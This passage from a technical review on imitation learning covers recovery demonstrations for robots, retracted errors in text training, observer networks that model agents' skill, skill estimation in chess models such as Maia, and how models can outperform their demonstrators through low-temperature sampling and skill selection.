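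Extra data from novices can still be useful. Guo and colleagues found that adding 40 worse demonstrations to 40 better ones helped about as much as adding 18 better ones. But the worse operators took 1.93 times as long per demonstration. If pay for recording time is the only cost, adding their demonstrations is cheaper only if their hourly pay is less than about a quarter of the better operators'.

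There is little evidence for the alternative of filtering out weaker demonstrations. *CuraEval* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of selecting from 300 demonstrations by the six operators. On Square, keeping the shortest half gave 76.5% success, against 70.7% for a random half and 79.7% for the full set. No selection did significantly better than the full set, although the results don't rule out gains of a few percentage points. One rule, which favoured diverse movements, kept 75 demonstrations, of which 51 came from the least skilled operators and two from the most skilled. Training on these gave 41.7% success, compared with about 60% for random sets of the same size.

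Quality scores can also measure something simpler than quality. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) recommends ranking demonstrations by the spectral power of their movements and reports consistent improvements in performance. Xu and colleagues showed that the version of this score they tested ranks demonstrations almost exactly by length. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026) reports that scores based on actions alone miss the structural defects that make imitators perform worse. Even an accurate measure of quality may not be the best way to choose demonstrations. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), the demonstrations that led to the most successful policies were not always the ones that other methods rated highest.

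### Recording recoveries on purpose

Slow or awkward demonstrations are different from recoveries, which are rare in large robot datasets. In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined a 1% sample of DROID, a widely used collection of robot demonstrations, and found a recovery in only 3.68% of episodes. So they asked operators to watch a trained robot and take over when failure seemed close. The operator moved the robot back to a familiar position and then completed the current part of the task, which ended the episode.

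An expert simply doing the task would not make the backward movement, because it undoes progress. But returning to a familiar position takes less precision than finishing a delicate step, and it lets the robot try again. If each attempt succeeds half the time and the robot can always return, three attempts in a row fail only 12.5% of the time.

With five hours of data, including ordinary demonstrations, the robot hung up a shirt in 78.3% of trials. An earlier system had reached 75% on a similar task with about 89 hours of expert demonstrations, but it used a different robot and model, so comparisons within the study are fairer. In those, the method needed at most half as much data as full demonstrations and did better than interventions without the rule about returning first. As in DAgger, Hu and colleagues kept the robot's mistaken actions out of the training data. They included the operators'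 interventions and used the robot's own actions only from episodes it had completed without help.

Such interventions take up operators' time. *EgoRecovery* (2026) has people stage failures and demonstrate recoveries with their own hands, which yields more than ten times as much usable recovery data per hour as controlling a robot. Hu and colleagues warn that staged failures may differ from a trained model's own failures. *RoboRecover* (2026) instead collects successful recoveries by other robot policies from situations where the main policy usually fails, then trains a separate controller on them.

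### Mistakes and dead ends in text

Published text has a similar gap, because writers usually delete their mistakes before publishing. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested the effect of including mistakes. They used computer-generated word problems in which the typical error is to start calculating a quantity before working out the others it depends on. At the start of each solution step, they inserted such an error with a fixed probability, followed immediately by a marker that retracted it.

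Two models trained on problems that needed at most 15 operations were tested on problems that needed 23. The model trained on error-free solutions reached 78% accuracy, while the model trained on solutions with an error probability of 0.5 reached about 94%. The second model saw fewer problems, because both trained on the same number of tokens. The errors did not need to be excluded from the training loss. A model trained with an error probability of 0.2 retracted fewer than 0.3 steps per problem on average.

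A model can train on so many errors and make so few because the errors were random. Suppose a step has two correct continuations and eight possible errors. With an error probability of 0.5, each correct continuation has a probability of about 25% and each error about 6%, so a model that takes the most likely continuation still chooses correctly. The grid novice, however, always made the same mistake in the same place, and taking the most likely continuation cannot remove a mistake that is itself the most likely.

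Detecting an error was much easier than correcting it. A probe with light additional training predicted with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to calculate, even in a model trained only on correct solutions. But using the probe to discard faulty steps and sample again raised accuracy only from 78% to 80%. Adding corrections later with LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small set of extra parameters, did not teach the model to correct errors either. Full retraining did, but it took about as much compute as including the corrections from the start.

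Search problems can involve longer detours. In the game Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives an example with the numbers 2, 3 and 5 and the target 10. The search first tries 2 × 5 = 10, but this leaves the 3 unused, and including it leads only to 13 or 7. The search then backtracks and tries 2 × 3 = 6, which leads to 11 or 1. Finally, it finds 2 + 3 = 5 and 5 + 5 = 10.

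In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained one model on complete searches of this kind, including dead ends, and another on only the shortest solutions. The first solved 51.27% of new problems and the second 25.73%, even though only about 57% of the recorded searches had reached a solution. Part of the advantage arose because a search counted as correct if the solution appeared anywhere in it, so the first model could make several attempts at each problem. The full searches may also be longer than necessary, since *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) found that a model trained on shortened searches performed no worse.

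### Choosing which mistakes to include

No single proportion of mistakes suits every dataset. Random errors that were clearly retracted did no harm even when half the solution steps contained one. Systematic errors are more dangerous, because a model trained without labels will reproduce them about as often as they appear in the data. When mistakes are systematic, it is safer to leave the mistaken actions out of the training loss and keep only the situations they led to and the expert's responses. Weak but successful demonstrations are worth adding when the model uses history and good data are scarce, though they are a poor substitute for good demonstrations that cost the same.

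Not every mistake needs a correction. Many of the Countdown searches failed, but each dead end was recognisable from the text. Corrections matter most when expert demonstrations are rare, as in the grid experiment, or when the model will have to act without supervision. For text, it is best to include corrections from the start of training. Invented errors may be enough, since Ye and colleagues got nearly the same benefit by inserting a later step of the same solution as a false start.

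Source labels are worthwhile whenever the records show who was acting and the same labels will be available when the model is used. Hiding some of the labels during training is a simple precaution. The grid experiment is the only direct evidence here, and its labels were always accurate, so labels based on guesses about skill could work less well.

A model may not need recorded mistakes if it can practise safely and receive a reward. *ZeroHero* (Sorokin, Volovikova and colleagues, 2026) trained small language agents only on an expert's successful episodes and then let them practise. In the survival game Crafter, one agent reached 14.3 achievements after practice, above the expert's average of 12. *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (Duan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses expert demonstrations as a series of waypoints, and the agent practises reaching those just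 beyond its current ability.

Besides testing the model with random detours, it is worth starting it in a bad situation, running it with and without the expert cue, and giving it extra time.

| Sign | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Does well until one wrong step, then fails completely | No recoveries in the data | Collect expert corrections in situations the model reaches |
| Makes the novices' usual mistake, then corrects it | Systematic mistakes without labels | Add labels, or exclude the mistaken actions from the loss |
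| Succeeds only when the prompt contains the expert cue | A label on every record | Hide some labels in training and supply the cue in use |
| Succeeds, but too late | Slow demonstrators | Use faster demonstrations, and report success at several time limits |
| Often retracts steps on easy problems | Too many inserted errors | Insert fewer, or exclude them from the loss |

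## Testing whether a model has learned how skilled its demonstrators are

In the robot experiments by Mandlekar and colleagues, models with memory may have inferred which kind of operator was acting, but success rates can't show whether they did. A direct test needs demonstrators whose skill the researchers know, and evidence that the model's predictions depend on that skill. Artificial agents suit this best because researchers can build whatever population they want. Chess players are the next best choice because their ratings measure their skill.

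### Predicting agents that act at random

Rabinowitz and colleagues called their observer network ToMnet, after "theory of mind", the psychologists' term for understanding what others want and believe. Its character net turns recordings of an agent's past episodes into a short list of numbers that summarises the agent. A second network summarises what the agent has done so far in the current episode. A prediction network combines both summaries with the current situation and gives probabilities for what the agent will do next. ToMnet receives no labels for agent type, and its weights stay fixed after training. The weights therefore hold what the training agents have in common, and the character summary records how a particular agent differs from the others.

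The simplest agents had five actions (a step in one of four directions, or staying put) and a fixed probability for each. The researchers drew these probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random sets of probabilities that add up to 1. Its parameter α controls how evenly they are spread. With α = 0.01, nearly every agent takes one action almost all the time. With α = 3, most agents use all five. For each value of α, the researchers trained a separate ToMnet on 1,000 agents, giving it between zero and ten of an agent's earlier actions to predict the next one.

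Bayes' rule gives the best possible prediction for this task. If an agent has taken an action k times out of n, the chance that it takes the action next is

(k + α) / (n + 5α).

Before any observation, the predicted chance of each action is 0.20 for both populations. After one observation, the predicted chance that the agent repeats the action is (1 + α)/(1 + 5α), which is 0.96 for the first population and 0.25 for the second. ToMnet came close to the best predictions for the population it had trained on and did worse on agents from another population. The table also gives the best predictions for an even mixture of the two populations.

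| Earlier actions, all the same | Chance of a repeat, α = 0.01 | Chance of a repeat, α = 3 | Chance of a repeat, even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

When the two populations are mixed, the observer has to infer both what the agent prefers and how consistent it is. The probability that the agent comes from the consistent population starts at 50%. It stays there after one action, rises to 79% after two identical actions, and falls to 5% after two different ones. When Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a ToMnet on both populations together, it learned to make both kinds of inference without being told that there were two populations.

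The formula also shows that training on the wrong population harms predictions more when an observer trained on consistent agents meets an erratic one than in the reverse case. Suppose an observer trained on consistent agents (α = 0.01) has seen one action by an agent from the erratic population (α = 3). It gives a repeat a probability of 0.96, but the true probability is 0.25. Its average loss on the next action, measured as the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, is 3.50. An observer trained on the erratic population would have a loss of 1.60, and guessing evenly among the five actions gives 1.61. In the reverse case, an observer trained on erratic agents has a loss of 1.40 on a consistent one, which is worse than the 0.21 that was possible but still better than guessing. A model trained only on consistent demonstrators is therefore likely to be far too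 confident about an erratic newcomer's next action after seeing just one.

These agents had no goals, so the experiment concerns consistency rather than skill. Consistency doesn't imply skill, because a person can make the same mistake every time.

### Agents with goals and limitations

The next agents were planners in a small maze with four objects. Taking an object ended the episode, and each agent got almost all its reward from one favourite object. Agents lost 0.01 reward for every move and 0.05 for every bump into a wall. They computed the best route under these rewards, so all were perfectly competent.

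ToMnet learned to predict this competent behaviour. Even without data on past behaviour, it predicted that agents would move out of corners, and that an agent who could reach only one object would take it, since ending the episode avoided further penalties. Isolated steps from a few earlier mazes improved its predictions. When the researchers limited the character summary to two numbers, the summaries of agents with the same favourite object were close together, although the researchers had not explicitly trained ToMnet to infer rewards.

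The researchers then raised the movement penalty to 0.5 for 20% of the agents, so these agents generally went to the nearest object. If an agent had previously made a long trip for an object, ToMnet predicted that it would seek the same object from anywhere in a new maze. If the agent had taken the nearest object, ToMnet's prediction was less certain and leaned towards a nearby object again. A rough calculation supports this uncertainty. Suppose an ordinary agent's favourite object is the nearest one in a quarter of mazes, and a high-penalty agent always takes the nearest. An agent seen taking the nearest object then has a high movement penalty with probability 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 0.5.

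The high-cost agents planned as well as the others and differed only in their movement costs. An observer who assumed that every agent had the same low costs would have mistaken the high-cost agents for poor planners.

Rabinowitz and colleagues introduced real differences in ability with neural-network agents that had learned by trial and error. These agents got the most reward by visiting a subgoal and then taking their favourite object. There were three kinds:

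- Blind agents received only their own previous action and reward, and could remember them.
- Memoryless agents saw a window of five by five cells around them, but reacted only to what was currently in it.
- Remembering agents had the same window and a memory.

ToMnet was trained on 120 of these agents and tested on 120 others that had learned from different random starting points. From each agent's past behaviour, it predicted that blind agents would go straight until they hit a wall and then turn, that memoryless agents would take objects as they came across them, and that agents with memory would explore and look for the subgoal. It also separated the memoryless agents into two groups that the researchers hadn't known about, one that followed walls on the left and one that followed walls on the right.

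To see what ToMnet had learned about each agent, the researchers penalised it for storing unnecessary information in the character summary. Two of the remaining dimensions then encoded the kind of agent and two encoded its favourite object. For blind agents, the summary didn't indicate a favourite, because an agent that can't find its favourite object can't show a preference for it. In a related experiment, the summaries clearly distinguished blind agents from agents with a window of three by three cells, but barely distinguished agents with seven by seven windows from those with nine by nine. A predictor can learn little about differences in ability that seldom affect behaviour.

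ToMnet also learned to predict mistakes that came from missing information. In some episodes, the objects swapped places when the agent reached the subgoal. ToMnet received the whole maze, but if the swap happened outside the agent's view, it predicted that the agent would head back to where its favourite object had been. It made similar predictions even when no swaps had occurred in training. However, it didn't fully separate what the agent could see from what it couldn't, and predicted that changes outside the agent's view would have some effect on the agent's next step.

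To test how much the predictions depend on knowing the agent, which qualitative examples like these don't show, Rabinowitz and colleagues removed parts of ToMnet or gave it the character summary of a different agent from the same batch.

| Information available for predicting the next action | Loss on training agents | Loss on new agents |
|---|---|---|
| Current situation only | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| Current situation and past episodes | 0.84 | 0.86 |
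| Current situation and current episode so far | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| All three | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| All three, but with another agent's character summary | 1.57 | 1.69 |

With the wrong summary, the prediction network did slightly worse on new agents than a uniform guess, which has a loss of 1.61, so it was relying on the summary. Because the summary covers both the kind of agent and its favourite object, the swap doesn't measure the effect of ability alone. Swapping summaries only between agents with the same favourite object would isolate that effect.

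The third row shows why a test needs new agents as well as new episodes. A ToMnet that used only the current episode seemed as good as one that used past episodes on familiar agents, but its loss was clearly higher on new agents.

### A chess model's estimate of skill

Karvonen looked for an estimate of player skill in a chess model that wasn't designed to produce one. The model was trained on the text of 16 million human games, without ratings. His probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with an error rate of less than 10%, compared with about 31% for a probe on a network with random weights.

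That comparison excludes players rated between 1550 and 2050, although most of the games came from players rated between 1550 and 1900. Karvonen had first trained a probe to predict the exact rating from activations between turns 25 and 35. Its average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for the random network. This improvement is much less striking than the result of the later comparison, partly because the ratings in the data were so close together that even a poor method could make fairly accurate predictions. A 150-point lead also gives a player only a modest advantage, with an expected score of about 70%. The model had learned to tell weak players from strong ones, but there is little evidence that it could estimate an ordinary player's rating precisely.

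Karvonen built a skill vector to test whether the estimate affected the model's play. He averaged the model's activations over 2,000 games by strong players, did the same for 2,000 games by weak players, and subtracted the second average from the first. Adding a multiple of this vector to the activations during a game should make the model behave as if the players were stronger, and subtracting it should do the opposite. The model then played 5,000 games in each condition against the weakest level of Stockfish, and a draw counted as half a win.

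| Start of the game | Win rate, unchanged | Win rate, vector added | Win rate, vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

Converted to Elo, adding the vector was worth only about 23 points from the normal start but about 230 points after random moves. If Karvonen is right that random moves make the model predict weak players, the vector restored some of the ability it had stopped using. From the normal start there was less to restore. The players in the training data had an average rating of 1690, which was above the model's own level, so it was probably already playing about as well as it could. (Whether a model can play better than its demonstrators is a separate question.)

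Karvonen then applied the skill probe to 4,000 games with random openings, and it classified 99.4% of them as the work of weak players. This fits the explanation, but the probe had to choose between two classes and had been trained only on human games, so it might have put almost any strange position in the lower one. The win rates are stronger evidence, because if the model had played badly only because the positions were unfamiliar, it is not obvious why a difference between strong and weak human players would help it so much.

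The gains from adding the vector are more informative than the losses from subtracting it, since many kinds of interference could make a model play worse. Karvonen partly guarded against this by using only changes that left at least 98% of moves legal. He also tried several strengths and sets of layers and reported the best result for each condition. Choosing the best results could explain some of the 2.7-point gain from the normal start, which is only about three standard errors, but could hardly explain the 26.5-point gain. A smaller model showed the same pattern, and its win rate after random moves rose from 15.7% to 31.3%.

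### Models that receive a rating

Karvonen's model had to infer skill from the moves. A model that receives a player's rating can skip this step, but it still has to learn how players at each level choose moves. The Maia family of chess models is designed to learn this.

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) trained nine networks, one for each 100-point band of chess ratings from 1100 to 1900. Each learned from 12 million games between players in its band. The test was to predict the move a person had played in about 500,000 positions per band, taken from games outside the training data.

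Each network did best near its own level. The 1100 network was most accurate on players in the 1200 band, at 50.8%. The 1900 network reached 52.9% in its own band but only 46% in the 1100 band. The best band was usually one above the training band, perhaps because stronger players are easier to predict. *UniMaia* (2026), which steers chess models with written descriptions of a player, also reports that accuracy generally rises with rating, and attributes this to strong players being more consistent.

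Weakening a strong engine did not have the same effect, because the mistakes it then makes aren't the ones people make. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg limited how far ahead Stockfish could search, which is a common way to make it beatable. At every limit, it predicted strong players' moves better than weak players' moves. Even for fairly weak players, one of the strongest versions was usually the best predictor.

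The nine networks also show why it takes many moves to estimate someone's skill. The 1100 and 1900 networks chose the same move in 65% of positions, and in those positions a player's choice is often weak evidence of their level. If each move a player makes is 5% more likely under the 1900 network than under the 1100 network, one move barely changes the odds, but 40 moves multiply the odds in favour of the stronger level by about 7. *Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games* (2025) applies this idea by comparing players' moves with the policies of all nine networks to help estimate the players' strength.

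Separate networks each have their own random errors, so the predicted chance of the best move can go up, down and up again as the rating rises. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine networks with one that receives both players' ratings. The new network's probability for the correct move rose at every step up in rating in 27% of test positions, compared with 1% for the original networks. It also predicted moves slightly better, with an average accuracy of 53.3% against 51.4% for the best single Maia network.

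Part of that gain came from extra data. Using only the original Maia data, the new model reached 52.7%, and without the component that combines ratings with the position it reached 51.8%, so the component contributed about one percentage point. It had limited room to help, because most positions don't separate strong players from weak ones. Changing the rating of the player to move altered the predicted move in up to 22% of positions, while changing the opponent's rating altered it in at most 6%.

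Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) introduced Maia-3 in *Chessformer*. Maia-3 represents a rating as a point on a line between a "weak" vector at 0 and a "strong" vector at 5000, so a rating of 1500 is 70% weak and 30% strong. During training, they resampled the games to represent all skill levels equally, because most games would otherwise have come from the middle of the skill range. They compared the main systems on 884,049 positions from human games.

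| System | How it represents skill | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Maia | A separate network for each rating band | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | One of 11 rating categories | 52.0% |
| Allie, with search | A point between a weak and a strong vector | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | A point between a weak and a strong vector | 57.1% |

The differences in this table don't measure how well each system models skill. Maia-3 has a different architecture and also receives the previous seven positions, which Monroe and colleagues found improves accuracy substantially. Earlier positions may reveal a player's plans or something about their ability that the rating leaves out. *Matilda* (2026), which adds search to these models, describes Maia-3 as the most accurate current predictor of human moves.

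Predicting players' moves is also different from playing at their level. Allie, the system from *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), searches for longer in positions where people would think for longer. In online games against players rated from 1000 to 2600, its strength differed from theirs by an average of only 49 rating points.

A rating describes a group of players, but later models can adapt to one person. Earlier methods needed about 5,000 of that person's games to be useful. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) improved predictions by 1.9 percentage points with 800 positions, or about 20 games, by starting from similar players already in its data. Jacob and colleagues describe skill without a rating, by inferring how much planning a chess player does.

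### What changes inside the model when the rating changes

Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, examined whether Maia-3's rating input alters the whole computation or only the final choice. He raised the rating from 700 to 2500 in steps of 100 while leaving the model's weights unchanged. At each step he removed each of the network's 128 attention heads in turn (attention heads move information between parts of the input). He recorded how much each removal changed the score of a particular move, then calculated the average layer of the heads, giving more weight to those with larger effects.

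For moves that attack the king and queen at once, this average moved 0.52 to 0.88 layers deeper, depending on the piece, and it rose at each of the 18 steps. Blunders also shifted deeper, by 0.21 to 0.32 layers, even as they became less likely, so the shift isn't just a by-product of the model becoming more confident in good moves. The rating therefore affects how the network processes a position, not just its final output. The harder tactical puzzles didn't shift more than the easier ones, so we can't simply treat greater depth as a measure of how hard a move is to find.

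Jiao and colleagues tried to recover strong moves from Maia-2 when it was set to a low rating. Their probes for chess concepts had worked almost equally well at all ratings. To test whether the model could use this information, they retrained only its output layer, which turns the final activations into moves and holds 8.2% of the parameters. With the rating set below 1200, the share of best moves on new positions rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. Most of the gain remained even when they retrained the layer only on activations from the highest rating.

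The output layer may have learned something new during retraining, since it was trained on correct answers for one chess concept at a time and helped much less on positions involving other concepts. Jiao and colleagues therefore also strengthened internal features associated with the relevant concept, without retraining anything. This raised the share of best moves at the lowest rating to 42.7%, while strengthening random features raised it only to 16.3%. At low ratings, the model still had much of the information needed for the better move but used it differently.

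Tang and colleagues had found with their own probes that basic facts, such as whether the player could capture the opponent's queen, were equally easy to read at every rating, but Stockfish's overall evaluation of the position was easier to read at higher ratings. This is compatible with Jiao and colleagues' result, because the 172 concepts they tested are yes-or-no facts about the board, while an overall evaluation combines many such facts. But the claim that the model knows just as much at low ratings is true only of the concepts that someone has tested.

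### Skill and the amount of data

The nine original Maia networks are easier to compare than most, because each trained on the same number of games. Studies often change the amount of data along with the skill of the players. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) trained a separate model for each skill group on 10% of that group's games, so the models for more popular groups had more data. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) recounts an earlier study in which a model trained only on high-ranked players was worse at identifying such players from their moves than one trained on a larger group of amateurs. Because the two models differed in both the amount of data and the level of play, the result can't show which mattered.

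Some recent experiments keep the amount of data fixed. In the robot study, Guo and colleagues compared equal numbers of demonstrations by better and worse operators, and measured how well the robots performed a task. Balogh and Jelasity trained chess models on 500,000 random games or 500,000 high-quality ones, and measured whether the models' moves were legal. But a search found no experiments from 2025 or 2026 that vary demonstrators' skill at a fixed data size and then test what the model has learned about skill.

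The mixture formula suggests that a model gains from estimating skill only when its demonstrators differ in skill. A network trained on 12 million games by players rated 1500 to 1599, or only on games by grandmasters, would gain almost nothing from estimating skill, while one trained on 12 million games from all levels would gain a lot. If this is right, such an experiment would find that the range of skill in the data matters more than the average for whether a model learns to tell strong players from weak ones.

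### How to run the test

A probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use the information it detects, or if that information isn't about skill. Stronger players choose different openings, for example, so a probe could score well by detecting openings. A probe can also fail even if the model has an estimate of skill, because the model may store it in a form that a simple classifier can't read. A convincing test therefore combines a probe with evidence about behaviour, and the experiments above suggest the following order.

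1. Get a measure of skill that doesn't come from the model, such as ratings. If there is none, ask people to judge a few examples. Pan and colleagues estimate demonstrators' expertise from unlabelled data, but they still use five human queries to make sure that the groups they find get the right labels. Their estimates also become less accurate when all the demonstrators are poor and there are few of them.

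2. Set aside some demonstrators completely, so that none of their behaviour is in the training data of either the model or the probe. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, distinguishes this from testing a model of one particular person, which requires later games by the same person.

3. Train the probe on the model and on a copy with random weights. Add a probe that receives only simple facts, such as the opening and the length of the game. Report results for the whole range of skill as well as for the extremes, since Karvonen's two-group test looked much more impressive than his test on exact ratings.

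4. Give the model the same situation after different histories, one by a weak demonstrator and one by a strong one. In chess, different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. If the model has learned to infer skill, its predictions should differ, and each should fit new players of the corresponding level better than the other does.

5. Change the model's internal estimate and measure what happens. Use a random vector of the same size as a control, try the change in both directions, and check that the model still follows the rules.

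For the last step, a better measure than win rates alone is how accurately the model predicts the moves of players at different ratings, because any general improvement in play would also raise win rates. If adding a skill vector changes the skill level of the play that the model predicts, its accuracy should rise for players rated 2000 and fall for players rated 1200, much as it does between one Maia network and another. If its accuracy rises for both groups, the vector has improved the model in some other way.

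## Getting better behaviour from a model than its demonstrators showed

A model trained to imitate people can outperform all of them. Zhang and colleagues call this transcendence. They score each demonstrator by its average reward over a set of test situations, and a model transcends its demonstrators if its own average is higher than the best of theirs. Karvonen's skill vector didn't make his chess model transcend its demonstrators, because it mostly restored ability that the model had already learned from stronger players.

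### Lowering the temperature as a vote

When a demonstrator drawn at random handles each situation, the model learns the average of all k policies, so its expected reward is the average of the demonstrators' rewards:

R(average policy) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_k) / k ≤ the largest Rᵢ.

A model that samples directly from what it has learned can never beat the best demonstrator, and can match that demonstrator only if all the demonstrators are equally good.

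Lowering the sampling temperature τ changes the policy to

P_τ(a | s) ∝ P(a | s)^(1/τ).

At τ = 1 the probabilities are unchanged. As τ approaches 0, the model almost always takes its most likely action, the one with the most support among the demonstrators. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a majority vote, although the winning action only needs more support than any other single action.

Suppose players find the best move in a position 40% of the time and spread their errors evenly over six other moves, at 10% each. At a temperature of 0.5, the best move has a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and each error has a weight of 0.1² = 0.01, so the model plays the best move 0.16/0.22 = 73% of the time. Now suppose 40% of players still find the best move, but 45% make the same tempting blunder and the remaining 15% spread their errors over the other five moves.

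| Players' errors | Best move at temperature 1 | At 0.5 | At 0.1 | Top choice only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over six moves | 40% | 73% | almost 100% | 100% |
| 45% on one blunder, 3% on each of five others | 40% | 44% | 24% | 0% |

In the second case, a moderate reduction in temperature helps slightly because it removes the rare errors. A larger reduction makes the blunder more likely, until the model plays nothing else. Averaging does not remove errors that the players share, and adding more players with the same habit would not change that.

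Zhang and colleagues proved that a model sampled at a low enough temperature will beat its best demonstrator if and only if it would also do so by always taking its top choice. They also identified two cases in which a low enough temperature is certain to beat the best demonstrator. In the first, the model learns from just one demonstrator, who usually acts perfectly but sometimes picks an action at random. In the second, each demonstrator is perfect in one area and guesses elsewhere, and the test covers at least two of these areas.

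Averaging specialists can work even when each one knows little. If ten specialists cover equally common areas and every question has 50 possible answers, a specialist who is always right in their own area and guesses at random elsewhere is right 10% + 90%/50 = 11.8% of the time. The averaged policy also gives the right answer a probability of 11.8%, but it gives each wrong answer only 1.8%, so its top choice is always right.

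Before lowering the temperature, a developer can check whether the demonstrators tended to make the same mistakes by testing the model on a few hundred situations with known answers. If the model's most likely answer is right much more often than an answer sampled at random from the model, the demonstrators mostly made different mistakes. If it isn't, the developer needs some source of information other than how often the demonstrators chose each answer.

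### Chess models trained on weak players

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained chess models with 50 million parameters on games from Lichess. They capped the players' Glicko-2 ratings, which are similar to Elo ratings, at 1000 for one model, 1300 for another and 1500 for a third. Each model played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

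At a temperature near zero, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. A lead of 450 points corresponds to an expected score of about 93%, so the model capped at 1000 was far stronger than anyone in its training data. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap.

Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. The researchers took 100 games that the model capped at 1000 had played at near-zero temperature and compared its moves with those it would have sampled at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. One would expect this pattern if weak players play reasonably until they make a serious blunder, and different players blunder in different ways.

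However, the vote removed only some of the errors. The model chose Stockfish's preferred move about 30% of the time at near-zero temperature, compared with 23% at temperature 1.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because its players were too alike. A player rated 1000 may choose moves much like a 1500 player who makes random errors, but the same may not be true of a 1500 player compared with a 2000 player. To measure diversity, they calculated the entropy of players' moves in common positions, which is high when players spread their choices over many moves. Entropy was highest for the games capped at 1000 and lowest for those capped at 1500, as their explanation predicts.

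This evidence is fairly weak. Entropy also rises when players choose among several good moves, and it doesn't show whether they make the same mistakes. The researchers could measure it only in positions that occurred more than 100 times, which excludes most of the middle of the game. None of the three models played clearly above 1500, so 1500 may have been the limit for a network of this size that isn't given the board as input. Training a larger network on the games capped at 1500 would help separate the two explanations.

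### Denoising, selecting and generalising skill

Voting is only one way to outperform a group's members. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, distinguish three:

- **Skill denoising** removes errors that differ from one demonstrator to another.
- **Skill selection** follows whichever demonstrator knows the subject.
- **Skill generalisation** combines what different demonstrators know to answer a question that none of them could answer.

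They tested each with many invented facts about fictional people and places. Simulated experts wrote paragraphs stating what they believed, and a language model trained on these paragraphs then had to complete the true facts.

In the denoising experiment, every expert had the same chance of knowing any given fact and otherwise believed a random wrong answer of the right type, such as another country. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, GPT-2 was right more than 80% of the time when its most likely answer was always used. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to 20%. The number of experts mattered because a single expert gives the same wrong answer to a question every time, while the errors of 100 independent experts are spread over many wrong answers.

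Through selection, a model can outperform all its demonstrators if each writes mostly about the subject they know best. Suppose that a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions correctly and 30% of questions about cryptography, and that a cryptographer does the reverse. Each averages 60% on an even mixture of questions. If the lawyer writes 80% of the text on law and the cryptographer writes 80% of the text on cryptography, a model that matches the text will be right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78% of the time at temperature 1. It beats both of them because the subject of a question affects whose answers it is likely to imitate. If both wrote equally about each subject, the model would average 60%.

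For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues proved that this kind of improvement requires

E[(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) × (g(a | x) − g(b | x))] > 0,

where r is an expert's expected reward on question x and g is the expert's share of the text about it. Better experts must tend to write more about the questions they are better at.

The researchers divided the facts into 5,000 areas of expertise. An expert who knew a share s of an area wrote down each fact in it with probability αs + (1 − α), so at α = 1 experts wrote nothing about areas where they knew nothing. GPT-2 reached nearly perfect accuracy with enough experts, even when each knew only 1% of the facts, and accuracy rose with α.

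When expertise is rare, even a value of α slightly below 1 can make most of the text about an area incorrect. Suppose that 1% of experts know everything about the area and the rest know nothing. All the text about it is correct at α = 1, but only 17% is correct at α = 0.95 and 5% at α = 0.8. To answer correctly, the model then depends on the false statements disagreeing with one another, but people who share a common misconception make the same false statement.

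Generalisation was harder. The test might ask for a person's country of birth when one expert knew the town where they were born and another knew which country that town was in. A language model with a billion parameters learned the individual facts almost perfectly. It also trained on 80,000 combined facts that a single expert could have known, to show it how such questions work. It then correctly answered 34% of the questions that required two experts' knowledge, while simple guessing strategies based on which names and relations appear together got 20% right. Rewording the individual facts in several ways raised the model's score to 37%.

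Letting the model write out the intermediate step raised accuracy to over 60%. Each step is then a question that at least one expert could answer, so the task becomes selection. For text models, this makes written reasoning a better way to combine people's knowledge than relying on the model to combine it internally. The taxonomy does not cover the discovery of skills that no demonstrator has. Zhang and colleagues also say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

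### Asking for a higher score

If the records of demonstrators' actions also show how well each attempt turned out, a model can learn to predict actions from the situation and the score together, and a user can then ask for a high score. The Decision Transformer made this approach popular in 2021. Its training sequences include the return-to-go at each step, which is the total reward from that step to the end. When the model is used, someone sets a target return, the model produces an action that fits it, and the program subtracts any reward received from the target before the model produces the next action.

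*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a much smaller network that takes only the current situation and the desired return as input. It matched the Decision Transformer on most tasks in a standard set of simulated walking and running problems, so the transformer itself is not essential.

Asking for a score changes the probabilities according to Bayes' rule:

P(a | s, score) ∝ P(a | s) × P(score | s, a).

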